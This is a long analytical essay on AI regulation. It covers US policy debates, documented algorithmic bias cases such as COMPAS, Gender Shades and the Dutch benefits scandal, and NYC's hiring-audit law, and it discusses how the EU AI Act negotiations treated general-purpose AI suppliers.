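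IBM's proposal would have placed real duties on suppliers as well as on the businesses using their products, so it was quite different from permissionless innovation. It also suited IBM, which sold AI tools to many industries and could expect light duties for most of them. That is a reason to be a little wary of where IBM would have drawn the line for high risk. The basic idea is still reasonable, and IBM proposed it again to the US Senate in May 2023.

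### Rules that outlast a technique

Defenders of existing law also argued that legislators should specify the result they want and leave the method open. People will still want safe cars and fair loans even as engineers keep changing how they build AI. The National Science and Technology Council described one such change, from "expert systems," which programmers built by interviewing specialists and coding their rules, to machine learning, in which a computer derives its own procedure from data.

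Suppose that in 1985 a legislature had required the makers of medical advice software to file every rule their programs followed. The maker of an expert system could have complied. The maker of a modern neural network could file only its parameters, often hundreds of millions of them, and the council pointed out that this may be too much information for anyone to interpret. The law would either have kept better software off the market or produced filings that no one could use. A law that set a maximum rate of wrong diagnoses would have worked for both kinds of software.

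X also warned in its submission that early, prescriptive rules could predetermine which techniques were available to innovators. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the argument to proposals to make companies publish their algorithms. It thought inspecting a system's mechanics was a poor way to measure unfairness, because systems keep learning and changing. It preferred to let regulators audit a system when there was evidence of bias or other harm. In 2020, OMB's memo M-21-06 instructed agencies to follow this general preference for performance standards.

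Existing law is not entirely neutral between people and machines, because much of it assumes that a person is doing the work. AI100 gave examples from the law of liability. Courts normally award compensation only for injuries that somebody could have foreseen, so if an AI system behaves in a way its designers did not expect, a court may find nobody liable and leave the victim uncompensated. Criminal liability often also depends on what the defendant intended. As machines take over the work, the effect of such rules changes even if the legislature never votes to change them.

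Defenders can answer that officials should update the wording where it causes a problem, as NHTSA did with "driver". This is convincing for cars but less convincing for foreseeability, because foreseeability matters in nearly every kind of injury claim, so reforming it would mean dealing with AI across all sectors at once.

### What the public told the White House

The National Science and Technology Council reported a "general consensus" among respondents to the consultation that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". It said they had called instead for agencies to adapt existing rules as necessary. The council gave no figures. In *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten and Lyons (2016), the officials who announced the publication of the comments, counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit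 organisations and industry.

Readers can check the summary against OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reproduces and numbers the responses. Fifty-four of them (1 to 45, 100 to 106, 122 and 123) provide a rough test, but they are not a random sample, because the first 45 come mostly from people writing on their own behalf and a few people or organisations appear more than once.

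The council's summary fits the larger organisations well. The US Chamber of Commerce thought existing laws and regulators already covered AI well and that "broad, overarching regulation" would be a mistake. X wanted more expertise inside existing agencies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, saw no workable framework that would fit every use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest society of AI researchers, rejected "discipline-wide blanket laws" and preferred to regulate by problem domain and by how much autonomy a system had.

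They disagreed about the alternative. The American Action Forum expected much of the regulation to come from court cases. The Association thought individual cases make bad law, and it wanted legislatures to pass some reasonable statutes. It also asked the government to consider whether to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control of them.

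The individual respondents fit less easily into a consensus. Most wrote nothing about whether AI needed new rules, but OSTP had allowed respondents to skip any question, so their silence doesn't show what they thought. A student wanted to keep the safety regulations already in place. At least four others wanted broad controls. One proposed having an independent laboratory vet autonomous software, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. Another wanted committees to review programs before they could act on their own online, a third wanted government to regulate AI like a household utility, and a fourth wanted a law to put the technology in the public domain. "General consensus" therefore fairly describes organised opinion in this group but overstates the agreement among members of the public who wrote in.

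Thierer and colleagues read the same consultation in nearly the opposite way. They found that many of the comments called for precautionary measures, mostly because of concerns about discrimination and inequality. Each side had some reason to read the comments as it did, since the council was defending its own approach and Mercatus was warning of a threat. Both readings can also be right, because a civil rights group may see no point in a general AI law and still want strict rules against biased algorithms.

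### The forecast underneath

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI, such as translation or image recognition, and general AI, which would match a person across the full range of mental work. Researchers had spent decades trying to reach general AI by extending narrow methods, with little progress. The council explained that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not turn one solution into a general one. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Thierer and colleagues similarly expected most AI to remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, and useless for anything unrelated to its intended purpose.

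In 2019, before GPT-3, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property. Most commenters still treated general AI as a theoretical possibility for the distant future, according to Covington's *USPTO Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy* (2020), which describes the office's October 2020 summary of nearly 200 comments.

The council knew that such forecasts were unreliable. It noted that expert predictions for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that half the researchers in one survey saw at least a 50% chance of it by 2040. It also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip.

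The White House report nevertheless concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for research on longer-term ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worried about superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and quoted the recommendation to invest in long-term research.

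The council's reasoning was sound if general systems really were decades away. But a regulator able to test advanced models needs staff, legal powers and reliable tests, and these take years to build. If general systems might come sooner, the government cannot safely wait to start preparing.

The council wanted the government to watch for early warnings, and it had asked researchers what those might look like. Some suggested a single method that could handle a range of applications that had previously needed separate methods. GPT-3, which took its task from plain instructions, came close to that in 2020, but OMB's memo that November still focused on narrow AI.

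So the forecast about methods failed within four years, which affects some of the arguments more than others. The case for technology neutrality hardly depended on the forecast, because a rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute will become outdated as engineers learn to get more from the same compute, however general the models are. The argument from definition still holds for the word "AI", which still covers route planners and surgical robots. But its assumption that each system belongs to a domain with its own risks no longer holds, because a general language model belongs to no domain until somebody gives it a task.

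The case for leaving AI to sector regulators was complete only while every serious harm fell within a sector. These regulators are still competent to handle familiar harms. An employment regulator, for example, is still the best judge of whether a hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly, whichever model the tool uses. But a general model might also help someone write malicious software, which is outside the remit of any car, drug or credit regulator.

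The argument from cost is the most open to challenge. Part of it gets stronger as models become more general, since delaying one model now delays every product that firms would have built on it. But the advice to fix problems later gets weaker, because a flaw in that model affects all of those products at once. Mercatus could recommend waiting with some confidence in 2016, when a failure in one company's software would mostly not have spread to other companies' products.

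## The case for starting from the people affected

Civil-rights groups and critical researchers wanted much stricter rules than the trade bodies did, including compulsory audits and bans, but most of them also thought the rules should apply to uses rather than models. The harms they had documented happened when a court, police force, tax office or employer acted on a computer's output. The people affected usually had some legal rights against that organisation but few, if any, against whoever wrote the software.

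These critics started with the person harmed and worked backwards to find who could have acted differently. The White House's Blueprint reflects the same thinking, since its scope depended on a system's potential effects on people. This approach can also lead to the developer, as it does with the face classifiers below.

### Three documented cases

COMPAS is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe, derived it from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None of the questions asked about race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white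 defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the score's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to a defendant it had wrongly marked as a future criminal.

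Both sides had their figures right, and much of the conflict is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high scorers who reoffend, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses. Out of 100 people, the score correctly flags 100*p*(1 − *m*), and for each of those it wrongly flags (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the 100(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the rate of false alarms:

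*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even with the same *v* and *m* for both groups, Black defendants would have had about 1.6 times the false alarm rate of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) points out a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the error rates that made the story famous.

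Northpointe could have published its calculations, which it kept secret. But while the two groups' reoffending rates differed, it could not have satisfied both complaints unless its predictions were perfect. The courts had more power to prevent the harm, because they decided what a high score led to, such as a place in drug treatment or a longer prison sentence. In a Wisconsin case that ProPublica described, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's COMPAS score sentenced him to two years in prison. Northpointe's founder later testified that he had not designed the score for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months.

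Developers held most of the power over face classifiers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. They first found that 79.6% of the people in one standard set of test photographs, and 86.2% in another, had lighter skin. A program could do well on such a test and still fail badly on darker faces. They therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared results by sex and skin type. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

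The companies had chosen the training photographs and could have run this test themselves. A customer could also have found the errors but could not have retrained the program. All three companies released new versions, and a retest published in 2019 by Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, showed far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Public pressure on the developers had improved the product for every customer. But *Gender Shades* measured errors on a test and did not trace any of them to a decision about a real person. A wrong guess matters much more if it locks someone out of a building than if a shop uses it to pick an advertisement.

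The Dutch tax authority both developed and deployed a risk classification model, which it used from 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes racial profiling in the model's design, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty International, the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. Many had to repay sums they could not afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

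The tax authority could have removed the citizenship category from its model and required real evidence before treating a family as fraudulent. But a fairer model would have prevented only part of the damage. For years officials demanded back a family's whole benefit over small errors in its paperwork, and the courts let them. Some of the worst investigations did not begin with the model. A rule about how the state may accuse people of fraud would have covered these harms, which a rule about the model's accuracy would have missed.

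In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva write that Amnesty wanted governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity, or proxies for them, in scoring people to find crime or fraud suspects. The argument was still going on in May 2026, when NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had cited the risk of discrimination and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

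### Impact assessments and bans

The main federal proposal in the United States was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which three Democrats first introduced in Congress in April 2019. It would have instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to require impact assessments of "high-risk" automated decision systems from companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or personal data on more than a million people. Each company would have had to examine a system's design, training data and purpose, assess its accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and address what it found, without having to publish the assessment.

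The sponsors' second version, in February 2022, was more specific about uses and covered more of the supply chain. It applied to "critical decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare. Large companies that used automated systems to make these decisions would have had to carry out assessments, and so would considerably smaller companies that supplied them with the systems. Each would have had to send the FTC a summary every year, and the FTC would have published some of the information in a public register. For the hiring tool, both a large employer and its vendor would probably have had duties. The company that developed the language model might have had them too, depending on whether it could reasonably expect such a use. Congress did not pass either bill.

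Under an impact assessment, a use can go ahead once the company has dealt with the problems, but many campaigners thought some uses should be banned. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, did the same in 2020. Recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex, so the error rates in *Gender Shades* do not apply directly, but NIST found in 2019 that many recognition programs also produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a program matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera.

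More accurate software would address only part of the campaigners' objection. They also feared that police could follow anyone through a city, and greater accuracy would make that easier. This is the clearest reason to regulate a use directly, because no improvement to the model removes the problem. A ban is also simple to apply, since nobody has to agree on how to measure bias. But it gives up the benefits along with the harms, and it may not last if public opinion changes. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed it again for serious crimes.

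### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City tried a third design, the compulsory bias audit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

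The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't cover age, so an audit of the hiring tool in the earlier example would have missed its bias against older applicants.

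For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students looked for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023 they searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both.

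The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, and this uncertainty gave the study its title. Under city rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one of them would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the rules, or has hidden a bad result. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

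Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that line, and some reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer had a sound financial reason to withhold an audit. The city could fine it at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 might help rejected applicants bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

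In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported on the city's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

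### Uses, drafting and enforcement

The enforcement problems in this failure clearly do not come from attaching duties to a use. The department missed faults in documents that anyone could read online, and it would presumably have missed them in a developer's safety report too. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing the laws the city already has.

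The law's drafting did more damage, because whether the law applied depended on how heavily an employer relied on the tool, which only the employer knew. *Null Compliance* recommends tying the law to the tool's purpose instead, so that it would cover any software that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking. That would still be a use-based rule, and such a rule could also include a minimum impact ratio and a central register of audits. In Illinois, amendments that took effect in January 2026 require notice and also forbid discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

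A drawback of regulating uses, however, is that a regulator has to find them. Thousands of employers may use a tool from one vendor, and each makes its decisions in private. The vendor is much easier to find because it has a website and sales staff. New York City could not simply regulate vendors instead, since a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. A state or national legislature could have placed duties on both vendors and employers.

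*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what an audit can miss. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened candidates with software from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above 0.8. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions.

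Pooling hid the problem because a disadvantage in one job can cancel out an advantage in another. The city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers for an audit, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position instead. This supports the people who wanted to start from the decision, since the vendor's overall figures would have looked reassuring.

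In the same data, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were not recommended by the software for any of them, more than chance would predict. Some employers shared the same model, so a candidate it rejected at one company would automatically be rejected at the next. Each employer might pass its own audit while a few people were shut out of much of the market. Only the vendor, or a regulator with access to its records, could see this pattern across employers.

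### When the deployer cannot inspect the model

Employers often know very little about the software they have bought, which is an obvious objection to putting the duties on them. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe employers who are legally responsible for discrimination by software whose training data and workings they may not examine. New York City's Local Law 144 puts every obligation on the employer, and a vendor can refuse to help with an audit by citing trade secrets. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm.

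The objection is weaker for detecting bias than for correcting it. An employer can count whom the tool recommends without seeing inside it, if it has data on applicants' sex and race. Finding the cause is much harder. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of one vendor's program that reads CVs, another vendor's program that ranks them, and a cut-off score that the employer sets. Each part can look fair when tested alone, but the combination can still discriminate, and none of the three companies can change every part.

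Defenders of deployer duties reply that the employer can pass them on to the vendor. It can refuse to buy without test results, and its contract can specify who must repair a biased model, how quickly and at whose expense. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend terms like these, along with records of which version of the software made each decision. Some evidence suggests that a duty on customers also changes what vendors do. A month after New York began enforcement, *Null Compliance* had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover. Governments can push vendors harder when they are the customer, as Idaho did with its law on pretrial risk tools.

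Contracts work best for large buyers who know what to ask for. A bank with 50,000 staff can probably insist on an audit clause, while a restaurant chain with three branches will get the vendor's standard terms. The rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. Contracts also depend on the employer having something to fear, such as a federal discrimination case. Burrows, who used to chair the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil-rights law is one of the few tools available against biased hiring software. But the Trump administration has been attacking the part of that law that covers unintentional discrimination, and an employer that no longer expects a federal case has less reason to press its vendor.

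Bargaining is harder still if the vendor built its tool on another company's general language model. The vendor is then a small customer itself. Even if the vendor has promised an employer fairer scores, the model company is unlikely to retrain a model that thousands of other businesses use.

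## The case for duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI: the EU dispute of 2021 and 2022

A small vendor can rarely make a large model company fix its model, but a legislature can order it to. In 2021 and 2022, while negotiating the AI Act, EU governments argued about whether to do so. Under the first draft, a company that supplied a general model to other businesses had almost no obligations. National negotiators proposed making that exemption explicit, then reversed course within six months. They agreed that such companies should have duties but postponed deciding what most of those duties would be. They had settled their text before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

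An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, each prepare their own version and then negotiate a common one. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months. Slovenia, France and Czechia held it during the dispute, and each redrafted the rules on general-purpose AI.

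### A law built around purpose

The Commission published its proposal for the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal follows the method of EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a toy or a machine against legal requirements before selling it. The vendor of the hiring tool would have gone through five steps.

1. It classifies the tool by its intended purpose. The Commission listed high-risk uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. The employment entry, quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), covers systems for "recruitment or selection of natural persons", including software that filters applications. The hiring tool is therefore high-risk.
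2. It builds the tool to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. These concern risk management, the quality of the data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for customers, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It assesses whether the tool complies. For hiring software the vendor does this itself, from its own documentation, and no outside inspector has to agree.
4. It signs a declaration that the tool meets the requirements, which makes it legally responsible for that claim. It then attaches the CE mark found on many European products and registers the tool in a public EU database.
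5. After the sale, it monitors how the tool performs, corrects faults and reports serious incidents.

The employer, whom the Commission called the "user", had lighter duties. It had to follow the vendor's instructions, enter relevant data and watch for problems. Neither the vendor nor the employer needed anyone's permission to begin, but national authorities could investigate afterwards, order a product off the market and impose fines.

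The model company had almost no duties. GPT-3 fitted the Commission's broad definition of an AI system, but OpenAI sold it for language tasks in general and not for hiring, lending or policing. It therefore had no high-risk purpose at the first step, and the other four steps did not apply. This would have been true even if OpenAI had concealed nothing. The Commission could not have solved the problem by updating its list later, because it could add new uses only within the eight areas, and a general model is not intended for any of them in particular.

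All the duties therefore fell on whoever gave the model a purpose. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, read a clause in Article 28 of the proposal to mean that anyone who adapted a general system to a specific purpose, or trained it further on their own data, would have to "shoulder all responsibilities of the provider".

The vendor had to show that the data used to train its high-risk system were relevant and representative, but the model company had chosen most of those data and might not disclose them. Breaking the data requirements carried the highest fines in the proposal, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. A vendor with €5 million in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to six times that amount. Authorities had to take a small company's economic survival into account, so a fine of that size was unlikely, but a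 cautious vendor might well have decided not to use a general model.

The Commission's proposal was less clear about an employer that skipped the vendor and used a general model to rank its applicants. The Article 28 clause on changes of purpose applied only to systems that were already high-risk, and a general model was not. A court could perhaps have applied another clause to the employer, on putting a high-risk system into service under one's own name. The Commission had clearly written the proposal with finished products in mind.

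### Slovenia's exemption

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, objected in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, published on 4 August 2021. According to a reading note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, FLI's first recommendation was that the law should account for the full risks of AI, including future ones. FLI gave the example of GPT-3, which often associated Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder.

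Researchers at Stanford had measured this bias earlier that year by asking GPT-3 to continue a sentence that began "Two Muslims walked into a". Of 100 continuations, 66 involved violence. A vendor would want to know this before building a hiring tool on the model, even though it does not prove that GPT-3 would score a Muslim job applicant lower.

The Slovenian presidency moved in the opposite direction with its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). The draft added Article 52a, with an explanation that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Selling or using such a system would not, "by themselves only", bring it under the act. Anyone who put the system to a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider, even if they had not modified it. The same rules would also apply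 to open-source systems, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt.

For the hiring example, the results were clear:

- The model company owed nothing as long as it did not market its model for hiring.
- The vendor owed everything that the Commission had asked of a provider.
- An employer that bought the vendor's tool had a user's lighter duties. One that used the general model directly to rank applicants became a provider itself.

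Article 52a closed the gap in Article 28 and put the duties on the person who decided to use AI for something risky, as a use-based law is supposed to. But a café owner who pasted ten job applications into GPT-3 would in principle have had to write technical documentation for a model that OpenAI had built and she had never examined. She could not have done it, and OpenAI, the only company that could have done most of it, had no duty to help her.

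### The supporters' case

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to Article 52a at length in May 2022 with *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which explains the underlying problem using two image recognition systems. One looks for skin cancer and the other looks for potholes in roads, so each has one intended purpose. A system that can do both has two, and a general-purpose system can have many more, as well as uses that its developer never intended. Companies can also put software to a new use much faster than the EU can pass a law about it. FLI therefore wanted the act to cover general-purpose systems by default.

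Its main argument was the familiar one that a flaw in a general model passes into the products built on it, so a single failure could reach hundreds of them. If the model company tested for a bias, the vendors of those products would not each have to look for it separately. Each vendor would still need its own test, because a bias that is harmless in an advertising tool may be illegal in a hiring tool.

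FLI also argued that exempting general-purpose systems would hurt innovation, a concern usually raised by opponents of regulation. It cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that the exemption would leave the whole burden on downstream companies. For small firms, this could be too expensive or even technically impossible. They might lose access to the best models, and the model companies could end up building more of the products themselves. Even if a model company helped its customers voluntarily, the customers would remain fully responsible for any damage and would have no good way to recover the cost from the model company.

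"Impossible" was probably too strong, because customers of a general model can often reduce a flaw without being able to remove it. The Stanford researchers found that putting flattering words about Muslims before the sentence reduced the share of violent continuations from 66% to 20%. A vendor can do something similar in its own instructions to the model. But 20% was still higher than the figure for other religious groups, and a vendor would first have to know that the problem existed.

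FLI's evidence of harm was also uneven. It wrote that a chatbot built on GPT-3 had told a person to commit suicide, but the exchange came from a trial in which the health technology company Nabla had GPT-3 respond to an invented patient. The trial revealed a dangerous defect but injured nobody. Nabla was a downstream company, and it found the defect by testing the model for a particular use.

The remedy that FLI proposed was demanding. Providers of general-purpose systems would have had to:

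- meet the act's requirements on accuracy and security in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess misuse that they could reasonably foresee, and check regularly for new risks;
- give safety information to the companies that built on their systems;
- register the systems in the EU database;
- pass an assessment involving a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

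The last of these was stricter than the Commission's rule for the hiring tool itself, whose vendor could do its own assessment. A general model would have needed outside approval before sale even though most of its uses were harmless. FLI justified this by the number of companies that would rely on the result. It also wanted both the model company and the vendor to count as providers, so that neither could pass all responsibility to the other.

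### France's reversal

On 13 May 2022, the French presidency replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). They applied to systems whose providers intended them for generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. France wanted a fairer division of responsibility between the companies that supply these systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them.

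The French solved the problem of purpose by requiring providers of general-purpose systems to read "intended purpose", wherever it appeared in the requirements, as *possible* use in a high-risk system. This covered a language model that could rank job applicants, even if its developer had never mentioned hiring.

The model company would have had to manage risks, meet the data requirements, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. It would then have assessed itself, attached the CE mark and monitored the system after release. It would also have had to cooperate with the hiring vendor and give the vendor the information it needed, with some protection for trade secrets. France left out the requirements to keep automatic logs and to design for human oversight. This made sense because both depend heavily on the product that surrounds the model,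 and the vendor decides what a recruiter sees on the screen.

One of the two exemptions freed small and medium-sized companies from all of the duties. Under EU definitions, a medium-sized company can have up to 249 employees and €50 million in annual turnover, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue might have been exempt however capable its model was. This exemption fit poorly with the supporters' argument, because a flaw in a small company's model spreads to just as many products as a flaw in a large company's.

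The second exemption, in Article 4c, freed a provider of any size from all these duties if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of statistically significant trends of misuse also had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

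In the hiring example, the outcome now depended on whether the model company allowed hiring uses. If it did, it had to check its training data and document its model, and the vendor could use those documents in its own assessment. The vendor still had all of a provider's duties for the finished tool, and the employer still had a user's duties. If the model company banned hiring uses, its only duty was to act against misuse. A vendor that ignored the ban would have had the same duties as before and even less help in meeting them. The rejected applicant gained from the ban only if the model company enforced it.

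The French text combined elements of use-based and model-level regulation. Its duties depended partly on a system's generality and partly on whether someone might use it for a purpose on the Commission's list. Capability and training compute did not matter, so the definition covered a modest speech recogniser as well as GPT-3.

### "A whole technology"

Software companies wanted Articles 4a to 4c removed. In a joint statement on 27 September, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, and nine other associations argued that covering general-purpose AI would abandon the principle of matching duties to risk. They said it would also burden harmless software with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", hurt open-source developers and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

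According to Tech Monitor, the associations expected low-risk systems to face heavy scrutiny because nobody can define in advance how customers will use a general-purpose system. The act would then regulate "a whole technology regardless of its risk classification". They gave the example of a developer whose software extracts information from documents, and whose customers adapt it to anything from university transcripts to government forms. The developer would have to assess risks in sectors it knew nothing about. It would also have to keep monitoring how customers used the software, which might conflict with data protection law if the documents contained personal information.

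This fairly describes how wide the French definition was. The associations were also right that a useful risk assessment requires knowing how the software will be used. A developer can measure how often its software misreads a date, but how much the errors matter depends on whether the date is on a restaurant receipt or an asylum application.

They were less convincing about the act's structure, because a developer could avoid nearly all of the duties by excluding high-risk uses. Adam Leon Smith, a British industry representative to the group writing EU standards for AI, told Tech Monitor that the exclusion was a "get-out clause" that a developer could use by adding a line or two to its instructions. He also thought a component could be more dangerous when customers used it in ways its developer had not imagined. If the exclusion worked as he described, the developer of the document reader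 could sell to asylum offices and accept the duties, or give up those customers and avoid the duties. A use-based law gives the maker of any specialised product much the same choice.

France had left the most important question in its draft, whether the exclusion would hold, to the interpretation of "sufficient reasons". Almost anyone who publishes a capable language model has some reason to think that somebody will misuse it. If a regulator took the condition literally, few developers could rely on the exclusion, and the associations' warning about "a whole technology" would have been close to the truth.

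Open-source developers were the most exposed to such duties. The American think tank Brookings (2022) argued in August that the Council's approach would create legal liability for open-source general-purpose models. It expected this to discourage their development, concentrate power in large technology companies and prevent research that the public needs to understand AI. Allied for Startups' *Open Source* calls open-source software the backbone of European AI start-ups and argues that general-purpose AI is neither low-risk nor high-risk in itself.

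A developer that has published its model for download cannot see who uses it or cut off anyone's access, so it could hardly have met a duty to prevent further misuse. The exemption for small companies would have protected many open-source projects, but not the large companies that openly released the models most start-ups wanted to build on. Supporters of supplier duties had no complete answer to this problem. Mozilla, which favoured such duties, also wanted the act to account for the special nature of open source.

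### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI made its own case in private. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine article based on documents the Commission had released under freedom of information rules, made this public in June 2023. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which it later said policymakers had requested.

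"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It said it controlled those uses by running GPT-3 on its own computers and giving customers access through an interface, which let it review who signed up, monitor what they did and stop repeated abuse. It also said it gave extra scrutiny to proposed applications in law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services.

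One of its examples was hiring. OpenAI would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed. So in 2022 the hiring vendor could not properly have built its tool on GPT-3. OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it made employment decisions or was the primary input to them. It asked legislators to exclude software that only helps to write job descriptions, which the Commission's entry on "advertising vacancies" might have covered.

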